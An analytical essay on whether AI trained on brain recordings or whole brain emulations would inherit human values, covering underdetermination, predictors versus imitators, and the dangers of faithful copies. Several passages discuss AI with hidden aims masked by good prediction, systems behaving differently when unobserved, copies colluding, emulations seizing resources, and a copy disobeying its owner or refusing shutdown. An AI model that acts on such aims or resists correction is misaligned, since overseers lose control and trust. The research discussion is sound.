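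Donoso thinks the ratings that companies use to align AI models capture only part of how people value things, and proposes adding neural signals through "reinforcement learning from human brain". The signals would supplement ordinary training data in a general-purpose model without emulating any particular brain. Donoso calls this a middle ground between scaling up current systems and building new ones inspired by neuroscience. Brain-tuning has a similar aim. It means training an existing AI model further so that its internal activity better predicts brain recordings. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* describes it as bringing a model's internal representations closer to the brain's computations.

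Behaviour, however, is also a rich source of data, and it is far cheaper to collect. Mineault and colleagues cite estimates that speech conveys about 39 bits of information a second and many other kinds of behaviour at most about 10. In their survey of brain–computer interfaces, the best result from electrodes inside the cortex was about 13 bits a second, and the best from fMRI was about 7. These figures measure only what decoders extract in set tasks, so they may miss the hidden states that matter here. Still, they mean that the case for brain data depends on finding something behaviour can't reveal, and Mineault and colleagues say researchers should establish this before collecting data on a large scale. An early attempt to fine-tune language models on fMRI recordings of moral decisions found no benefit, which they suspect was because there was too little data.

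Engineers could also narrow the set without recording any brains. *Cognitive Emulation*, an online proposal, calls for building only AI systems that reach their abilities in a human way. A system that played chess well, for example, would do so for the same reasons a person does.

### Learning what many brains have in common

In *WBE and DRL*, Branwen suggests a way to learn the algorithm that people's brains share. The procedure is in the style of MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which finds a starting network that adapts quickly to new tasks, and it treats each person as a task. Branwen sketches it in one sentence, so the details below follow the standard version of MAML.

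1. Show many people the same set of images and record their brain activity. Create a starting network with parameters θ.
2. Pick one person, i, and train a copy of the starting network briefly to match that person's recordings:

   θᵢ = θ − α ∇L(θ; i)

3. Test the adapted copy on other recordings from the same person, and use its errors to improve the starting network:

   θ ← θ − β ∇L(θᵢ; i)

   where the gradient is taken with respect to θ, so it accounts for the adaptation in step 2.
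4. Pick another person and repeat.

L is the mismatch between the network's activity and the recordings, and α and β set the size of each step. The procedure favors a θ that needs only a small adjustment to fit each person, rather than one that resembles a particular person or even the average person. The starting network tends to capture what people share, leaving their differences to the adaptation.

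Branwen asks whether this would produce an image classifier that generalises more like a person and learns from fewer examples, but suspects that, for now, simpler methods with much more data would usually do better. The method could help with values if everyone shares the important ones. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay proposed in 2017 that human values rest largely on neural circuitry that all mammals share. If the recordings captured that circuitry's activity, a starting network might learn something about it.

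But honesty and restraint in the use of power vary a great deal between people, so the procedure leaves them to the adaptation stage. To get a trustworthy model, engineers would have to adapt the network to people chosen for their good character, which comes close to copying them. Branwen later moved towards copying in *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, which proposes training one model on as many people and kinds of brain data as possible, then specialising it to a single person with as few scans as possible. Branwen reasons that only "a few million letters of DNA, a few megabytes of personal history" separate one person from another. If that is right, a shared model would already be close to a copy of anyone.

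### From recordings to a body

The embodied digital twin that Mineault and colleagues describe would take three stages to build.

In the first stage, engineers would pretrain the predictive network on neural activity and behaviour. They would have to combine partial recordings from many animals or people, aligning data from different brains, instruments and sampling rates.

The second stage gives the network a virtual body, because a network that only predicts lacks the feedback an animal gets from its own actions, such as the change in its view when it turns its head. Engineers would build a virtual skeleton and muscles from anatomical scans and put them in a physics simulator, with virtual cameras for eyes. They would match the body's movements to those of a real animal, using software that tracks posture from video. Some senses are much harder to simulate. For example, rats and mice rely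 heavily on their whiskers, but researchers struggle to measure the forces on whiskers while an animal moves freely.

The third stage is further training inside the simulation. The recordings will lack some rare but important situations, and the virtual world will never quite match the real one. Engineers would correct for these gaps by having the network learn from examples of the right behaviour (imitation learning) or by trying things and learning from rewards (reinforcement learning).

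Mineault and colleagues describe an experiment by Aldarondo and colleagues that supports the idea that a body narrows the possibilities. A network trained to make a realistic virtual rat imitate the movements of real rats developed internal activity strikingly similar to activity in the brain circuits that control movement in real rats. But the experiment concerned how rats move rather than what they want. It also suggests that brain data may add less than hoped, because the network learned from the body and the movements, not from neural recordings.

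Reinforcement learning poses a bigger problem for the safety case than imitation does, because engineers decide what counts as success instead of only choosing which human or animal behaviour the model copies. They would use it mainly where there are few recordings, so the rewards they choose would shape the model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where human values were supposed to help most.

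One possible reply is to limit what reinforcement learning can change. *Mus siliconus* (2026) presents a digital twin of a mouse's nervous system, muscles and sense of touch, and leaves reinforcement learning as a future step. Reinforcement learning would act through the model's neural controller and tune interpretable parameters, while a faster loop between brain, body and environment produces the movements. This should keep the movements mouse-like and make changes easier to inspect, but it wouldn't necessarily preserve the mouse's motivations. Addictive drugs also act through the brain's own circuits, and they can radically change a person's priorities.

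Another reply is to derive the model's rewards from people's brain activity. Branwen suggests this for moral judgements and for feelings of safety or fairness, which people find hard to label. But no one could scan a person for every action the model tries, so engineers would need a second network to predict the brain response. A capable model might find actions that the second network scores as fair but people would not. Mineault and colleagues warn of a similar problem with artificial judges of a virtual animal's behaviour.

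### Safer than what?

The argument that an emulation need only be safer than the other routes to general AI is strongest when the alternative is an AI whose goals no human shares. A commenter on the online post *A world of competing human emulations* worries that some of the people emulated would be cruel. The author replies that this is a much smaller risk than unaligned AI, and plans to emulate a fairly large number of people (more than ten once the technology is well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone) so that the others could band together to enforce norms. This reply relies on emulating particular people who differ from one another, but thousands of copies of one network trained on shared features of the brain might all have the same flaw.

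The alternatives have also changed since Bostrom made his case for emulation. Language models already learn from what people write, and companies then train them on people's ratings. Donoso describes them as simulating an idealised human mind, knowledgeable and helpful, without any brain data. The question now is whether brain data makes a model safer than one that has already learned a great deal from people. Researchers could test this without building an embodied twin of a human. They could give one copy of a model brain data and another copy extra behavioural data that cost the same to collect, then compare how the two act in unfamiliar situations where values matter.

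A partly human system might also be more dangerous than a faithful copy, since it might lack the safeguards that an exact copy would have. It might, for example, pick up human ambition without human guilt. Even a faithful copy might not be safe. The 2018 literature review reports the worry that an emulated person might behave less morally than the original, because their surroundings and abilities would be so different. The review also reports an argument for brain-inspired designs, that people know a lot about human drives and could use that knowledge to anticipate dangers.

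Selecting only the good parts of the brain runs into a similar difficulty. In *Neuroscience and Alignment*, another online post, the author hopes that the brain contains "generators of values" that researchers could understand separately from everything else. A commenter objects that moral reasoning fits the brain it developed in as a puddle fits its hole, and might change in a much larger brain. The author replies that most people would still keep the drive not to kill their friends and family, and that finding out what values depend on is a technical problem. The reply is reasonable, but researchers would need to know which features of the surrounding brain and environment keep a value stable before they could safely move it.

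The research could make things worse even if the finished model would be relatively safe. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be very good, but solving between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad, because partial progress would make AI more capable without producing a safe emulation. This worry applies especially to models trained on brain recordings, because their purpose is to get useful abilities from brain data without solving the whole problem. Mineault and colleagues prefer research that improves safety without greatly increasing capability, yet they present embodied digital twins as a possible path to highly capable AI. They can fairly reply that companies are building such AI anyway, and that recordings and virtual animals would also help neuroscience and medicine.

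## The view that the model is a foreign predictor imitating a human

Sceptics of the inheritance view can accept that a network might one day predict a person's brain activity and behaviour extremely well and still deny that it would inherit the person's motives. They argue that recordings cannot single out the person's own process, that predicting someone is a different task from being them, and that machine learning fills gaps in the data with whatever works. A reply that defeats one of these arguments often does not answer the others.

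### Many processes fit the same recordings

A man might eat lunch at noon every day for a month while researchers record him. He eats because his energy runs down through the morning and he gets hungry. A network that has only learned to predict a meal at noon will fit these recordings as well as one that models his hunger. The two networks would make different predictions for a day when he skipped breakfast, but if the recordings contain no such day, the training error L is the same for both. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one explanation.

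The problem is worse for honesty. A shop assistant might hand in the correct takings because she cares about honesty, or because she expects someone to check. Trustworthiness depends heavily on how people act when they believe nobody will find out what they did. The data will contain few such moments, because people wearing electrodes know that someone is recording them.

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives an extreme example of underdetermination. Block argues against the idea that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything anyone might say to it. He imagines a typed conversation lasting up to an hour. The number of possible conversations is enormous but finite, so a very large team could in principle list every one in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by writing down what Block's Aunt Bertha might say. A simple machine stores the list.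 When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the next sentence. It does the same at each later turn, using the whole conversation so far. Block thinks this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would converse sensibly for the full hour.

He extends the argument to a robot that acts as a person would in every situation. Rounding off sensory input finely enough should not change behaviour, so the number of possible sensory histories in a given time is finite too, and programmers could in principle list a response to each. They could also list brain readings for each history, so the same logical possibility remains when a model has to match neural activity as well as speech.

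Nobody could build such a machine. If there are about 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of a typical length and an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them, the list would need (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block considers this objection and answers that his argument needs only a logically possible machine, because his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence is.

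That answer works against his opponents but limits what the thought experiment shows about a trained network. A network with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, too few to store anything like Block's list. If it does well on conversations or recordings it was not trained on, it must be using regularities in them. The thought experiment also doesn't show that a mimic would be dangerous. If the programmers wrote exactly what Aunt Bertha would say, the machine would be as honest as Aunt Bertha in every conversation, however strange. We should worry about mimics that match a person only in the situations researchers recorded.

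In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami disputes Block's conclusion about the machine, arguing that its use of language, not its inner workings, reveals its lack of intelligence. If that is right, studying behaviour closely enough could expose a mimic of this kind.

Block also mentions a smaller mimic, which is a better guide to what a network might become, because limited capacity rules out the giant list but not a set of simple tricks. This mimic would combine a modest store of conversations with the tricks of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist. ELIZA looked for key words in order of priority, so a sentence mentioning both "father" and "everybody" drew a stock reply about fathers. The program was two hundred lines long, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

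Defenders of inheritance can still argue that tricks become expensive. Suppose a network pays for the length of its rule plus the length of a list of the rule's exceptions. Let the rule "lunch at noon" cost 10 bits, a model of hunger 50 bits, and each day on which the noon rule fails 8 bits. With n such days, the noon rule costs

10 + 8n,

which equals the cost of the hunger model at n = 5. From the sixth irregular day onwards, the more compact explanation is the true one. (The numbers are invented, but any rule with exceptions behaves like this.)

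So limited capacity favours learning the true process only if the data contain enough cases where the shortcut fails. The data may well contain enough for everyday perception and movement. But situations that test a person's character, such as a chance to betray a friend for a great reward, are rare in life and rarer in a laboratory, and a network can handle a few of them as exceptions. Capacity may not be the constraint anyway. When Tolias's group trained its model on 73 mice, the limiting factor was the amount of data, not the size of the model.

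Matching internal activity gives defenders a second and better reply. If the man eats an unusually large breakfast, he may still sit down to lunch at noon out of habit, so his behaviour looks the same as usual. But an electrode that picks up some trace of his hunger would show the difference, and the rule that he eats at noon would predict its signal badly.

Training on brain recordings does not rule out every mimic, because the network only outputs predictions of brain activity, and its layers can compute them in any way that gives the right numbers. Defenders can point out that each prediction goes back into the network as input, so the predictions cause one another, much as brain states do. But the sequence matches the brain's only as long as each prediction is right, and underdetermination leaves it uncertain whether the predictions will be right in situations the recordings do not cover.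 Matching internal activity still weakens the argument that the model is a foreign predictor, by an amount that depends on how varied the recordings are and whether they reach the parts of the brain that matter.

### Predicting a person and being one

Even a predictor that was right in every situation might not resemble the person it predicts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, made this point about language models in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He was answering people who thought that a model trained on human text could never become more capable than the humans who wrote it.

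Yudkowsky points out that a predictor may need more ability than the source it predicts. The internet probably contains a list of large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to make it. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the primes from the product has to factor the number, which is far harder. Similarly, a person makes mistakes without trying to, but an outside mind must know a good deal about that person to predict the next mistake. If that mind then played the person as an actress plays a part, it would make the same mistakes on purpose. Yudkowsky notes that this would not make it as error-prone as the person.

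Something similar holds for brain recordings. A person's brain does not have to work out what state it is in. It is in that state, and the next one follows. A network that sees only a few noisy channels has to infer the state and spread its bets:

P(next reading | history) = Σ_z P(next reading | z) × P(z | history)

The sum runs over every state z the brain might be in. An angry person is in one of these states, but the network might give a 70% probability to anger and 30% to fear.

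This could matter for a model trained on many people. Suppose 95 out of 100 people in the data would return a lost wallet, and a short history doesn't reveal which kind of person the model is continuing. A well-calibrated network will predict a 95% chance that the wallet is returned. If engineers start a thousand copies from that history and let each act on a randomly drawn prediction, about fifty will keep the wallet, whereas an honest person would return it every time. The network has learned how honesty varies in a population without having any one person's honesty. A longer history from a single person would reduce the uncertainty about which kind of person the model is continuing, which is one reason to train on individuals.

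Yudkowsky concludes that because language models face a different and harder task than being human, it would be surprising if they solved it by thinking as humans do. This inference is the weakest step in his post. A commenter replied that brains also work to reduce prediction error, in their case about the next sensory input, and that predicting the activity of light-sensitive cells in a human retina is, at the limit, as hard as predicting the next word on the internet. On this account, people and language models differ in the data they predict, their architecture and their resource limits. Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to rebut the claim that imitation caps a model at human ability, and agreed that a sweeping comparison of the two tasks, with both solved perfectly, would be false.

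Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that people predict sense data in the same sense that language models predict text, and that at levels of description where people aren't predictors, language models aren't either. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that "it only predicts" settles whether a system has a mind, because knowing what engineers trained a network to do doesn't tell us what goes on inside it.

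But the reply does little to show that a model would inherit human motivations. A person's brain predicts other people, but that person's own hunger, fears and attachments don't come from the people they predict. A poker player can therefore predict a greedy opponent's next bet without being greedy.

The best reply to the sceptics depends on how detailed the predictions are. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post observed that one can predict many things without simulating them, but that the more a prediction has to reveal about its subject, the more closely something inside the predictor must correspond to a simulation of it. Predicting that a stranger will stop at a red light takes no insight into the stranger, but predicting a friend's entire stream of thought from hour to hour might take something very like the friend. If engineers then let only those predictions move a body, the predictor could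 act only through its predictions of the friend. The difference between predicting a person and being that person may therefore do little harm when the predictor is very detailed, unless it has aims of its own.

### Aims that good prediction would hide

Block discusses an older argument about actors that explains this fear. Different combinations of mental states can produce the same behaviour. For example, someone in pain, with ordinary preferences, will wince and reach for a painkiller, and so will someone who feels no pain but has an overwhelming desire to seem to be in pain. Block notes that the argument does not seem to work for intelligence, because anyone able to fake intelligence perfectly would surely need to be intelligent (his list-searching machine gets around this by having no mental states at all). But it does work for caring about people, since a system that cared about nobody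 but wanted above all to appear caring could pass the same tests as a kind person.

Values are therefore harder to establish from behaviour than competence is. A network that predicts a kind volunteer perfectly might do so because something in it works like the volunteer's kindness, or because accurate prediction happens to serve some unrelated aim for now. The training error would be the same in both cases, and the difference would appear only when the network could serve its own aims better by predicting badly or acting in some other way.

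This is possible, but the sceptics need a reason to think it likely. One popular account of language models, from the pseudonymous writer janus, makes it look unlikely. Janus calls models trained purely on prediction "simulators" and, in a passage quoted in the same discussion, compares them to a predictive model of physics, which can calculate how a physical system would develop by applying its rules over and over. A weather model can simulate a hurricane without having the goal of producing one. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* describes how early writers on AI safety, who had no capable systems to study, imagined several kinds of AI, including agents, which pursue a built-in goal without further human intervention. Training a network to predict does not obviously produce an agent.

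The training process also gives a more specific reason for doubt. When a network trains on existing recordings, its predictions don't affect what comes next in them. Plans for the world would therefore not help it during training, and they would take up some of its capacity. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post also argued that text manipulating people into handing over power would be a prediction error, since no human source would have produced it. Another replied that this assumes the system ends up doing what its designers trained it to do, which is the point in dispute.

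The reply that a predictor need not have aims is convincing while the model is trained only to predict fixed recordings. It is much less convincing for the last stage of building an embodied twin, when engineers train the network with rewards, because its actions then affect what happens next and planning can increase its reward. The network could acquire aims from this training while still predicting human recordings as well as before. Even a simulator with no aims of its own could be harmful when run, because it reproduces the simulated person's anger, ambition and pursuit of goals.

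### What machine learning puts in the gaps

The forum author who thinks that partial progress on brain emulation would do harm also objects to using machine learning for the parts of a brain that researchers cannot measure. This objection is about structural emulation, and it would apply even to a model with no hidden aims. Suppose a project has copied a brain's wiring but does not know how its neurons change over hours and days. The engineers could model those changes with a trainable component and adjust it until the whole system performs well. The component would be there because it works, and many components that work are not human. The author thinks the case for alignment by default rests on copying a human, so each such addition weakens that case.

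Gaps of this kind will be common. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* expects that physical limits on whole-brain recording will probably force researchers working on mouse and human brains to extrapolate from partial data. Current large simulations already have large gaps. In 2024, as Schons describes, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, at a resolution a million times coarser than the width of a cell, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. They filled these gaps with educated guesses rather than training, but any simulation with such gaps has to fill them somehow.

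A recording-trained model has no copied wiring, so in one sense its whole mechanism is filler, but the argument is less damaging than that suggests. Engineers who tune a structural emulation for performance select filler that works, whereas in a recording-trained model they select filler that predicts a human, which is at least a standard of human likeness. The forum author anticipates this and answers that imitation produces a fairly accurate imitator much more easily than a mechanism that would carry over to new situations as a human's does. That answer is sound, but it repeats the underdetermination argument, so the same replies apply.

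The gap-filling argument is strongest when engineers train for performance as well as prediction, as they would with an embodied twin. Suppose they minimise

L(θ) + λR(θ),

where L is still the prediction error, R measures failure at tasks the engineers have chosen, and λ sets how much the tasks count. Now take a parameter u that affects the model only in situations the recordings do not cover. Changing u leaves L the same, so ∂L/∂u = 0, and each training step changes u by

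−αλ ∂R/∂u,

where α is the step size. The tasks alone determine u. The recordings could fill a library and still have no influence on it. If engineers leave out the tasks, u keeps whatever value the starting network gave it, apart from side effects of the training method. Better prediction scores offer no protection, because they measure L.

Matching internal activity doesn't help with parameters like u either, because the brain data doesn't cover the missing situations. Limited capacity doesn't help with them either. It may push the network to use one mechanism for familiar and unfamiliar situations, which would be welcome if the mechanism were human, but a compact nonhuman mechanism that scores well on the tasks would satisfy the objective equally well.

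Filling the gaps with human data does help. Branwen's proposal to pool recordings from many people would let a model use what it learned from others where one person's data runs out. This is a good reply for situations that somebody in the data has faced, but it cannot cover new ones, such as running at a thousand times human speed. A network that starts as a language model would also begin with a great deal of human influence, though from people's writing rather than their brains.

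This argument has two limits. First, many gaps have nothing to do with values, and the forum author agrees that an emulation need not reproduce every molecule. If twenty filled parts did matter, and each had an independent 95% chance of preserving the person's values, all twenty would succeed only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). But with two such parts the figure is about 90%, and nobody knows how many there are. Second, a model with foreign parts could still treat people well. Block similarly thinks it would be chauvinism to deny intelligence to imagined Martians who talk, trade and make films as we do but whose minds work quite differently. However, we could no longer presume that the model treats people well because it is a copy of someone who does, so engineers would have to establish its good behaviour by the same means as for any other AI.

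### Agreement in familiar cases, divergence elsewhere

On both views, a well-trained model should behave like the person in situations like those in the recordings. Schons compares language models, which finish sentences as a person would despite an architecture unlike the brain's, to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping. An aeroplane and a goose behave alike on a short trip, but on a longer one only the goose will land because it is hungry.

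The two views differ on how the model will behave in situations missing from its training data. If the model has inherited the man's hunger, it will look for food early the first time it misses breakfast, even if the training data included no such day. If it has only learned to imitate him eating at noon, it will wait until noon. Similarly, a model that had inherited someone's honesty would stay honest when it became certain that nobody could check, as far as that person would have. A model that had only learned to imitate how people behave when observed might not, and its earlier behavior might give no sign of this.

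On the mimicry view, a model's accuracy on new recordings made under familiar conditions should be a poor guide to its behaviour under unfamiliar ones. Adding another thousand hours of the same activities should improve that accuracy much more than it improves behaviour under unfamiliar conditions, while a few hours of something unusual could improve that behaviour a great deal. On the inheritance view, accuracy under familiar conditions should be a better guide, because a single process would be producing the behaviour in both settings.

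The kind of error should differ as well. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post described how ChatGPT, when writing chess analysis in 2023, would report the capture of a queen that was still on the board and then continue as though the queen were gone. Chess books don't make that mistake. Current models are far better at such things, but the example shows how a foreign process fails. A flawed copy of a person should fail more like a person who is tired, frightened or ill.

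A single divergence would not prove that a model was a mimic, since a copy made from poor data would also go wrong, and errors can build up in either once it runs on its own predictions. The pattern across many situations would be better evidence, especially if researchers chose cases in which the human motive and the likely shortcut lead to different actions. To do that, they would have to know which shortcuts were likely, which is fairly easy for hunger but much harder for loyalty or restraint, because psychologists disagree about what produces these traits in people.

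## The view that even a faithful copy of a person is not safe

Some critics of emulation accept that a good enough model of a kind person would be kind, but they still would not trust it with much, because human motives include some dangerous ones and a copied person would live in conditions that no human has faced.

### Flaws that come with the copy

Mineault and colleagues discuss the first point under the heading "Are Humans Safe?". They list war, favouritism, and the biases and mental shortcuts that leave people open to manipulation, and they cite Descartes's opinion that great minds are as capable of great vice as of great virtue.

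Even if a model reproduced such flaws at exactly their human strength, some would do more harm in a copy. People tend to put those closest to them first, and an emulation's closest relations would be its own duplicates. A woman who bends a rule for her sister does little damage, but ten thousand copies of her, all willing to bend rules for one another, would be a large faction. They might instead become rivals, since they would want the same things. Being easy to manipulate would also be more dangerous in a copy, because an argument that fools one copy will probably fool the others, and anyone who got hold of a copy could rehearse arguments on it in private.

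A reader of Katja Grace's notes in *Superintelligence 27* suggested using elephants as the template instead, because they are very intelligent but don't hunt or make war. Another reader replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year. This is a good objection, because aggression has sources other than hunting. Engineers therefore can't expect to get rid of it by choosing an animal that seems gentler.

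### Conditions no one has lived in

The worry that such conditions might make a copy behave worse than the original goes back to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, according to the 2018 *AGI Safety Literature Review*.

The biggest changes would be speed and copying. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, an essay on the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, explains that together they could turn one uploaded brain into a vast population of very fast thinkers. Hanson imagines emulations running the economy while some biological people live on their investments in it. The essay's author thinks this is too hopeful, because clever emulations would find a way to take that income, and biological people would then die out unless the emulations chose to support them. That conclusion is too hasty, since plenty of people who could rob the weak don't. But even without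 being cruel, emulations could leave everyone else worse off just by competing as hard as ambitious people do now.

Speed would also isolate an emulation. If it ran at a thousand times human speed, it would wait nearly three hours of its own time for a person who took ten seconds to answer a question, and a calendar year would last a thousand years for it. It could hold a normal conversation only with other emulations. Nobody knows how that would affect its concern for ordinary people.

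The first structural emulations would probably avoid the worst of these conditions. The online essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) estimates that a detailed simulation could run at about five times human speed at most, because thousands of processors would have to synchronise after every simulated tenth of a millisecond. At that speed, a ten-second wait for an answer would feel like fifty seconds. A model trained on brain recordings should need far less computation for each moment of activity, so it could run much faster and in many more copies, which would put those copies in stranger conditions.

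An emulation could also edit itself. There is an old argument in AI safety that this need not change its values, because an agent that judges a proposed edit by its present goals will refuse any edit that would make it pursue them less. According to the 2018 review, the argument holds only if the agent judges its future by its current goals, can predict how the edit will change its behaviour, and has goals that do not themselves favour being changed. People fit these conditions poorly, because they often misjudge how a change will affect them, and many want to be calmer, braver or less tied to someone they have lost.

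*Technology will destroy human nature* describes a slide that might begin on a bad day, when someone makes themselves slightly happier and then finds the idea of permanent bliss less repellent. The person produced by each edit approves the next. If every edit removed 1% of someone's concern for others, a hundred edits would leave about 37% of it (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and no single edit would have seemed important.

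Emulation offers a safeguard here that drug users don't have. Engineers could keep an unedited copy of the person and require its consent to every edit, so that the original person judges the total change. This works only while the unedited copy, or someone who listens to it, controls the edits.

Changes of this kind matter less if the copies need to behave well only for a while. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon describes emulation as a possible help in building safe AI rather than a stable resting point. In a two-year project run at five times human speed, a copied person would have to stay honest for ten years of their own time, and many people stay honest that long.

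Whether copies gain great power depends on the world as well as on their character. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They also find that emulation looks comparatively safe if computer owners can keep others from using their machines, but is more likely to destabilise relations between states if attackers can easily steal processing time.

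Theft would also put the donor's values at risk. A thief could edit, deceive or threaten a copy of a good person, and nothing in the donor's character would prevent this. The world has added enormous amounts of AI hardware since 2014. A model trained on brain recordings would run on that hardware from its first day, so its arrival would be much less gradual than Eckersley and Sandberg hoped.

### What we already know about people

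Defenders of emulation can answer that every other kind of mind is stranger. People have thousands of years of experience with human motives such as greed, loyalty and ambition, but none with the motives of a mind designed from scratch. Daniel Eth, who compared three routes to general AI in 2017, thinks emulation is probably the safest, especially if engineers copy unusually moral people. The 2018 review also reports an argument from Jilk and colleagues that it will be hard to prove anything about any kind of general AI. That argument has held up well so far, since today's language models came without any mathematical guarantee of good behaviour. If no design comes with a proof, the familiarity of human motives should count in emulation's favour.

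Societies also get decent results from flawed people through courts, elections, auditors and a free press. These would partly restrain a copy that feared punishment and wanted respect.

But such institutions depend on differences between the people in them. Suppose a company requires two signatures on every payment, and each employee would approve a fraudulent one 1% of the time. If their lapses are independent, both will approve a fraudulent payment 0.01% of the time. If both are copies of the same person with the same information, the figure is close to 1%, about a hundred times higher. Institutions also rely on the people they govern living at about the same speed as the people who check on them, and on everyone eventually dying, since old age has ended many tyrannies that courts could not.

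A society of emulations could restore the first condition by copying many different people and giving them power over one another. It could restore the second by running the auditors as fast as everyone else. Both remedies rely more on copies to control other copies.

The best argument on this side is that an emulation could be tested far more thoroughly than a person. An employer can't offer a job candidate the same bribe a thousand times, but engineers could repeatedly restore an emulation to a saved state and offer it the bribe again, varying the details. If it refused in all of 3,000 independent trials, they could be 95% confident that its rate of giving in was below about 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

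That is far better evidence than we have about any living person, but it is weaker than it looks. Copies facing a million such offers a day could accept a thousand of them and remain within the limit. Each trial also starts from the same saved state, so the trials would miss corruption that develops over years of flattery and success. An intelligent emulation would also wonder whether the offer was a test.

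Testing an emulation also raises a moral problem. If the emulation is a person, engineers would be tempting, frightening and resetting someone thousands of times. Even a careful testing programme could be one of the worse things people do to emulations. Saad (2025) urges people to consider the moral implications of how emulations are developed well before any exist.

### What choosing a donor can secure

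A panel choosing whom to copy could exclude people with a history of violence and look for candidates who have kept their word for decades, including when doing so was against their interests. But the panel would observe how candidates behave in ordinary life, and it would need to know how they would behave in conditions that none of them has lived in.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Give every candidate a score for character in ordinary life, and imagine a second score for how well a copy of them would behave with great power. Put both on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, assume that they follow bell curves, and let r be the correlation between them. If the panel picks the best of n candidates, then

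expected conduct of the copy = r × (expected highest score among n candidates).

With a thousand candidates, the highest score averages about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If r is 0.3, the copy's expected conduct is about one standard deviation above average, better than that of roughly five people in six. That is a worthwhile improvement, but the uncertainty about this particular copy hardly shrinks, because its standard deviation is √(1 − r²), or about 0.95. If r is 0.1, the best candidate's expected conduct is better than that of only about 63% of people. No one knows r, and no one can measure it until copies with great power exist.

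The people who volunteer to be uploaded may also be poor candidates. The online post *3. Uploading* points out that people presumably wouldn't volunteer if they knew they would become slaves or second-class citizens, and concludes that society must either forbid uploading or give uploads something close to human rights. If uploads had no rights, many of the remaining volunteers would be desperate or dying. If uploads could expect wealth and influence, the offer would attract people who wanted those things, and some of them would be good at seeming modest.

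An admirable donor might also be hard to control. Gandhi, the donor in Mineault and colleagues' example, spent much of his life disobeying authorities he thought unjust. If a faithful copy of him discovered that a company owned it, it would probably disobey the company. That might be entirely to its credit, but Gandhi would be a poor choice of donor for a developer who wanted a dependable worker or a system that accepted being switched off.

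Engineers have less choice of donor when they train a model on brain recordings. The most plentiful human data in the public archives come from people with epilepsy, whom doctors selected because they were ill. Training needs so much data that engineers would be reluctant to discard most of it over concerns about the donors' character.

### Averaging over many people

If engineers can't choose well, they might hope that pooling many people would cancel out their faults. Write the strength of some fault in person i as a shared part s plus an individual part eᵢ. The average over n people is

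s + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n.

If the individual parts are independent and average zero across the population, the second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, so pooling would remove one donor's gambling habit or private grudge. It would also remove rare virtues, such as a willingness to give up absolute power if only one donor in a hundred had it. The shared part s stays the same however many people contribute, and the faults that worry Mineault and colleagues, such as partiality and susceptibility to manipulation, are largely shared.

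Pooling data from many people can also produce a character that no one has. Suppose that half the people who catch a thief confront him and half walk away, and that some recorded signal is +1 in the first group and −1 in the second. A network trained on squared error that can't tell which group a person belongs to will predict 0, a state that none of those brains was in.

Something odder happens when a model adopts the most common answer to each question separately. Imagine three people who find an envelope of cash.

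| | Is the money stolen? | Should people report stolen money? | Would you report this money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three is consistent. The majority thinks the money is stolen and that people should report stolen money, yet would not report it. This is a well-known problem in voting theory.

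A network with a long enough history of one person could identify that person and avoid both mistakes, but it would then be imitating individuals again, including their faults. The most sensible compromise may be to train on everyone and then adapt the model to several carefully chosen people, who could check one another. That would keep the benefit of everyone's data, but any partiality the donors share would remain.

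### People and language models as objects of trust

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* challenges the idea that a copied human would be more trustworthy than current AI systems. Its author argues that engineers can see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and will have put much more effort into designing, aligning and testing the model. The author also doubts that even a perfect emulation would stay trustworthy in such unusual circumstances.

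The point about visibility applies to living people but much less to emulations. An emulation is software, so engineers could read every variable in it as it ran. They would still lack a way to tell which variables amount to honesty or resentment, and they have only a partial way to do this for language models. A model trained on brain recordings would belong to the same family of networks as a language model, so many of the same tools would apply to it.

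A better reason to prefer language models is the effort that has gone into testing and correcting them. Companies have observed them in enormous numbers of conversations, many with users trying to make them misbehave, and can retrain them when something goes wrong. Nobody could correct an emulated person so freely. The essay's author notes that small biochemical changes already alter people's personalities considerably, and that making an emulation much more intelligent would be a far larger change, with effects that are hard to interpret.

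Yet all this testing took place while the models had limited power. People have a longer record of holding power, but it is mixed, with many tyrants and a few leaders who, like George Washington, gave up power when they could have kept it. Neither side has settled the matter, because the evidence on models is limited and the evidence on people is mixed.

Humans' track record would be a reason to trust a model trained on brain recordings only if the model were shown to have the motives that produced that record. The model would also start without the years of public use that language models have had.

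### If only part of a person comes through

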